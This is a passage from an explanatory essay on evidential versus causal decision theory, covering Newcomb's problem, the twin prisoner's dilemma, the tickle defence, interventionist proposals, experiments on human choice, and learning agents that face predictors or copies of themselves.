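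This argument applies to the current choice but not to the rest of a sequence. A planner often has to forecast whether it will carry out a later step, and other people can still assign probabilities to its next move. An agent that refuses to assign P(a) can still assign P(o | a), which is all that evidential decision theory needs to rank the options. In Newcomb's problem, someone could use earlier players' results to estimate how often the opaque box is full for people who take only that box. The causal answer requires the further claim that a free choice cuts the link between an action and its causes.

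Richard Jeffrey's theory, the standard form of evidential decision theory, assigns probabilities to an agent's options just as it does to other propositions. It recommends the option that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Arif Ahmed, a recent defender of this approach, has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads to choices that are inconsistent over time.

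Supporters also point to agents built alike. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the copies make the same choice with probability s, the evidential values are

- cooperate: 3 × s
- defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s)

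Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal planner instead holds the other copy's probability of cooperating fixed at some value q. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better.

The causal calculation correctly describes what would happen if an experimenter forced one copy to cooperate, since this would not change the other copy's choice. But if nobody interferes, two deterministic copies with the same input must choose the same action. When the causal planner argues for defecting, it gives weight to outcomes that cannot occur, such as defecting while the other copy cooperates.

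### The tickle defence

Some philosophers argue that evidential reasoning leads to the causal answer once an agent takes into account everything it knows about itself. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people fond of cats. If the parasite affects whether people pet cats only through a feeling of fondness, someone who has noticed the feeling learns nothing more about the parasite by petting a cat. This argument is called the tickle defence, and the feeling is the "tickle". Stern's *The Chances of Choices* names Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent defenders.

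We assume that 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people feel fond of the kitten, and that people pet it with probability 0.875 if they feel fond of it and 0.125 if they don't. These values give the same petting rates as before, 80% for infected people and 20% for healthy ones. Half the population is infected, so someone who feels fond of the kitten is infected with probability 0.9, whether or not they pet it.

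| | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling unknown | −7 | −2 |
| Feels fond of the kitten | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Does not feel fond of it | 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0 | 0.1 × (−10) = −1 |

An evidential planner that knows its own feelings pets the kitten, as a causal planner would, because those feelings block the back-door path between the parasite and the action. The expert's label blocked the same kind of path in the prize-or-frog game.

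The defence works only if the agent can observe everything that links its choice to the latent variable. Stern gives a counterexample in which Newcomb's predictor considers both the player's inclination and whether the player will follow through on it. Suppose that, among players inclined to take one box, the opaque box is full for 99% of those who do so and 20% of those who change their minds. An evidential planner who has noticed this inclination still expects $990,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both, so it takes one box because its choice is still linked to the prediction.

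### One decision rule for both camps

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute is misplaced. They suggested that both camps could rank options by conditional expected utility, as Jeffrey does. On their view, the camps disagree about whether to condition on the ordinary event of taking one box or on an intervention that brings it about. In a causal graph, the intervention is an extra node with an arrow into the action and no incoming arrows. Conditioning on the ordinary event favours taking one box, while conditioning on the intervention favours taking both.

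*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) develops the proposal and extends it to "exotic" situations, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers. The paper covers only agents who are certain which causal model is true, and the proposal has problems when an agent is uncertain.

One difficulty is that a player who faces a reliable predictor has no reason to think they are intervening, because the predictor could not foresee an intervention. Stern describes a possible reply, that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices and that every genuine choice is an intervention. On this view, the player should ignore the possibility that they are not intervening, even if it is far more likely. Jeffrey himself later suggested that Newcomb's player may not be making a genuine choice.

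The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* objects that this reply requires the agent to have too much freedom. If prior causes fully determine an agent's choice, its causal model may not contain any intervention on that choice. Many robots would be in this position, yet they still face decisions. Even where an intervention exists, it may not be the agent's own doing. For example, random electrical activity in the muscles could occasionally make a person take one box whatever their disposition. That activity is an intervention in the technical sense, but conditioning on it would be the wrong way to evaluate the person's options.

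### Uncertainty about the causal model

A further objection, which the post credits to earlier work by Stern, applies even if the agent can intervene. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under H1, the agent intervenes to smoke with probability 0.9, and a good outcome (staying free of cancer, say) also has probability 0.9. Under H2, both probabilities are 0.1. In each hypothesis, the intervention and the outcome are independent. But if the agent conditions on its own intervention I,

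P(H1 | I) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

P(good outcome | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The probability of a good outcome was 0.5 beforehand. The agent is certain that smoking does not affect the outcome, but deciding to smoke still makes a good outcome look more likely, because the decision is evidence for H1.

Stern makes the same point with two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. The first gives both rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a probability of 0.8, and the second gives both 0.4. Each treats the two events as independent. Someone who finds the forecasters equally credible should start with a probability of 0.6 for bad air. If they then see rain in New Orleans, they should raise it to about 0.67, because the rain is evidence that the first forecaster is right.

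One solution, from David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, is to calculate an option's value under each causal hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the agent's existing beliefs about the hypotheses. The good outcome then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes. This treats the causal hypothesis as a latent variable whose probability doesn't change when the agent acts, as Ortega and Braun did in their example with green and red lights.

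*Conditioning and Intervening* attributed the whole disagreement to how the action is described. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* concludes that the Lewis–Skyrms rule removes the need for a separate intervention for each action. In Newcomb's problem, the rule treats "box full" and "box empty" as two hypotheses with fixed weights, and taking both boxes is better under each. But the modeller still has to decide which facts belong in the hypotheses, a problem that Everitt and colleagues' causal planner also has.

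Stern instead keeps the evidential rule and restricts what counts as a choice. He proposes that, just before a genuine choice, every option must have the same objective chance. In the smoking example, intervening (I) would then have probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, so it would not favour either, and the good outcome would keep its probability of 0.5. Stern acknowledges that this may seem too strict, since upbringing and personality dispose people towards particular choices. The proposal also excludes the choices of a deterministic program, because one option has a chance of 1. He does not claim to have settled whether the proposal is true.

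Foreknowledge creates a different problem. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. The cause could be smoking or a genetic condition, and the baby's outlook is better if it is smoking. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition and all of them are underweight. Of the rest, 30% are underweight if the mother smokes and 5% if she does not. Given the oracle's news, the probability that the baby has the condition is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%, if she intervenes to smoke, and 69% if she intervenes not to.

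Smoking has no effect on the baby's genes, but the choice is evidence about them because the baby's weight is a collider. The choice remains evidence even when treated as an intervention if the agent already knows something that happens later. The order of seeing and doing matters here, because if the agent first updates on the oracle's news and only then imposes the choice on the model, the probability of the condition stays the same whatever she does.

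### Do people treat their choices as interventions?

Psychologists have tested how people reason when they choose, which is a separate question from how they should reason. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) propose that people make deliberate decisions by using simplified causal models and imagining interventions.

*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support the theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of the situation, not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. The paper also discusses faulty causal inferences, including self-deception.

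*Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes an earlier experiment by the same two psychologists that separates causal from evidential reasoning. Participants learned that two events went together. The experimenters told some participants that the first event caused the second, and others that an unobserved common cause produced both. People who wanted the second event chose to bring about the first if it was a cause, but were comparatively indifferent if it was not. An evidential planner that relied on the correlation alone would have made the same choice in both cases.

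These participants only had to read about the causal structure. Nichols and Danks tested whether people could learn it from examples. They showed 48 students a series of plants, then asked them to choose one of two fertilisers to make their own plant bloom, for a reward of $1 if it did. In the first condition, plants bloomed 75% of the time with fertiliser 1 and never without it, while fertiliser 2 had no effect, and 45 of the 48 students chose fertiliser 1. In the second condition, both fertilisers worked, but fertiliser 1 was stronger, and 39 chose it.

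Another test offered a choice between fertiliser, which added nitrogen to the soil, and nitrogen itself. Nitrogen made the plant bloom 80% of the time and paid $1 when it did, for an expected $0.80. Fertiliser made it bloom 60% of the time and paid $3, for an expected $1.80. Of 16 students who read a description of these odds, 11 chose the fertiliser.

The students chose well even though they often misjudged how strong the causes were. For instance, they gave the useless fertiliser an average rating of −23 on a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to 100 (always causes it). But in these experiments no hidden variable affected both the fertiliser and the flowers, so seeing and doing gave the same probabilities, and an evidential planner would also have chosen fertiliser 1. The results show that people can use what they have learned about causes, but give no evidence that people treat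 their choices as interventions.

### Learning to act in front of a predictor

A program that learns from rewards can face a predictor even if it has no theory of choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. It gives the example of self-driving cars that are known to be cautious. Other drivers behave as usual around a single car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, because they don't know it is doing so. But if every car of that type always drives cautiously, other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them.

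Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, keeps trying every action from time to time, and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable. This means that every action the policy sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

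In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the player's probability p of taking one box, but not which action the player will draw. The expected reward is 10p for taking one box and 5 + 10p for taking both. Taking both is always worth 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. But the average reward of a policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest if the player always takes one box.

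The table compares ratifiable policies with the best policy in four problems. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose, and the traveller gets 10 points for avoiding him. In the coordination game, two copies each get 2 points if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The prisoner's dilemma here has the payoffs given earlier. In both of these games, the copies follow the same policy but make their random draws separately.

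| Problem | Ratifiable policies (average reward) | Best policy (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Always take both boxes (5) | Always take one box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time (5) | The same (5) |
| Coordination game | Always A (2); always B (1); A one time in three (0.67) | Always A (2) |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Always defect (1) | Always cooperate (3) |

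In these problems, an agent that knows its own policy learns nothing more about the predictor or the other copy from the action it draws. Knowing the policy has the same effect as noticing the feeling in the tickle defence. The choice of policy still matters, and the causal and evidential answers agree on it if it is made early enough. A designer who writes the program for both copies should make them cooperate, because the program causes both moves. A learner that scores individual actions never compares policies in this way.

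Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assigned values to whole policies converged to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. A learner that eventually stops trying other actions can also settle on always taking one box, because it may never find out that taking both would pay more.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, meaning that a tiny change in action probabilities never causes a sudden jump in rewards. But a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner never uses that policy, because it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value. It cannot settle on either city, because whenever it favours one, Death goes there and the other becomes the better choice.

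A softmax learner can do better because its probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with that action's estimated value, and it becomes more selective over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives 5 points. The only ratifiable policy in this variant is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs per setting, the learner reliably found this policy if it became selective slowly enough.

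Slow learning is not always enough, though. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, but learning pushes a softmax learner away from that policy. They prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles in this problem. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, if a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 10. They have no proof for this game, but in five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the favoured action kept changing, at longer and longer intervals.

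### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues call their self-predicting agents embedded Bayesian agents. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it can estimate how likely other agents are to cooperate in the universes where it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues call the link between such agents functional similarity. It can arise because developers built two agents from the same base model, or because separate agents found similar solutions to similar tasks. Many earlier proposals for cooperation required agents to read each other's source code, but functional similarity does not. They also show that the link follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description can apply to both. A prior that favours short descriptions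 therefore always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

In game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium if none could do better by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Meulemans and colleagues define an alternative, the embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's behaviour is optimal given the agents' true similarities. Identical copies can then cooperate, because each correctly expects the other to make the same choice. The concept builds on work by Spohn, who later developed an account of rational choice that allows for causal links between the players' decision processes.

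In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy only has to be optimal given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the universe it is actually in.

An agent might learn how similar another player is by seeing whether their choices match. Suppose it gives probability 0.3 to the other player being its copy and 0.7 to it being a stranger who cooperates half the time. Both hypotheses predict the agent's own moves equally well, and the agent cares only about the current round. It expects the other player to make the same choice with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This is below the 5/7 threshold for cooperating, so it defects. If the other player is its copy, it defects too, and the match raises the probability of a copy to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. The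 probability of matching choices is then about 0.73, which is above the threshold, so both cooperate in the next round.

If the alternative to a copy is instead a player who always defects, cooperating is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. The other player's defection fits both hypotheses equally well, so the agent's beliefs stay the same. Two copies with these beliefs would defect forever and get 1 point per round instead of 3. They would be in a subjective embedded equilibrium, and neither would see evidence against its beliefs. An agent that cared enough about later rounds might cooperate once to find out whether the other player is a copy.

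A causal decision theorist would object that even a correct belief about similarity is irrelevant, because an agent's move does not affect its copy's move. Meulemans and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent that is part of the world should treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. This reply is persuasive for exact copies, because the same computation produces both moves. It is weaker for agents that resemble each other only in their past behaviour.

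Suppose an agent learns from records in which partners made the same choice 90% of the time because they had agreed on it beforehand. If it is then paired with a stranger and treats its own choice as strong evidence of the stranger's, it will value cooperating at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. But the agent and the stranger have no agreement linking their choices, so this is self-delusion, with the recorded partners' agreement as the latent variable.

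The guarantee addresses this by requiring the agent's prior to include the right universe, a condition that is especially hard to meet when agents are all trying to predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. No computer could run the resulting agent exactly. Today's language models also predict actions and observations together, but nothing comparable ensures that they consider the right universe.
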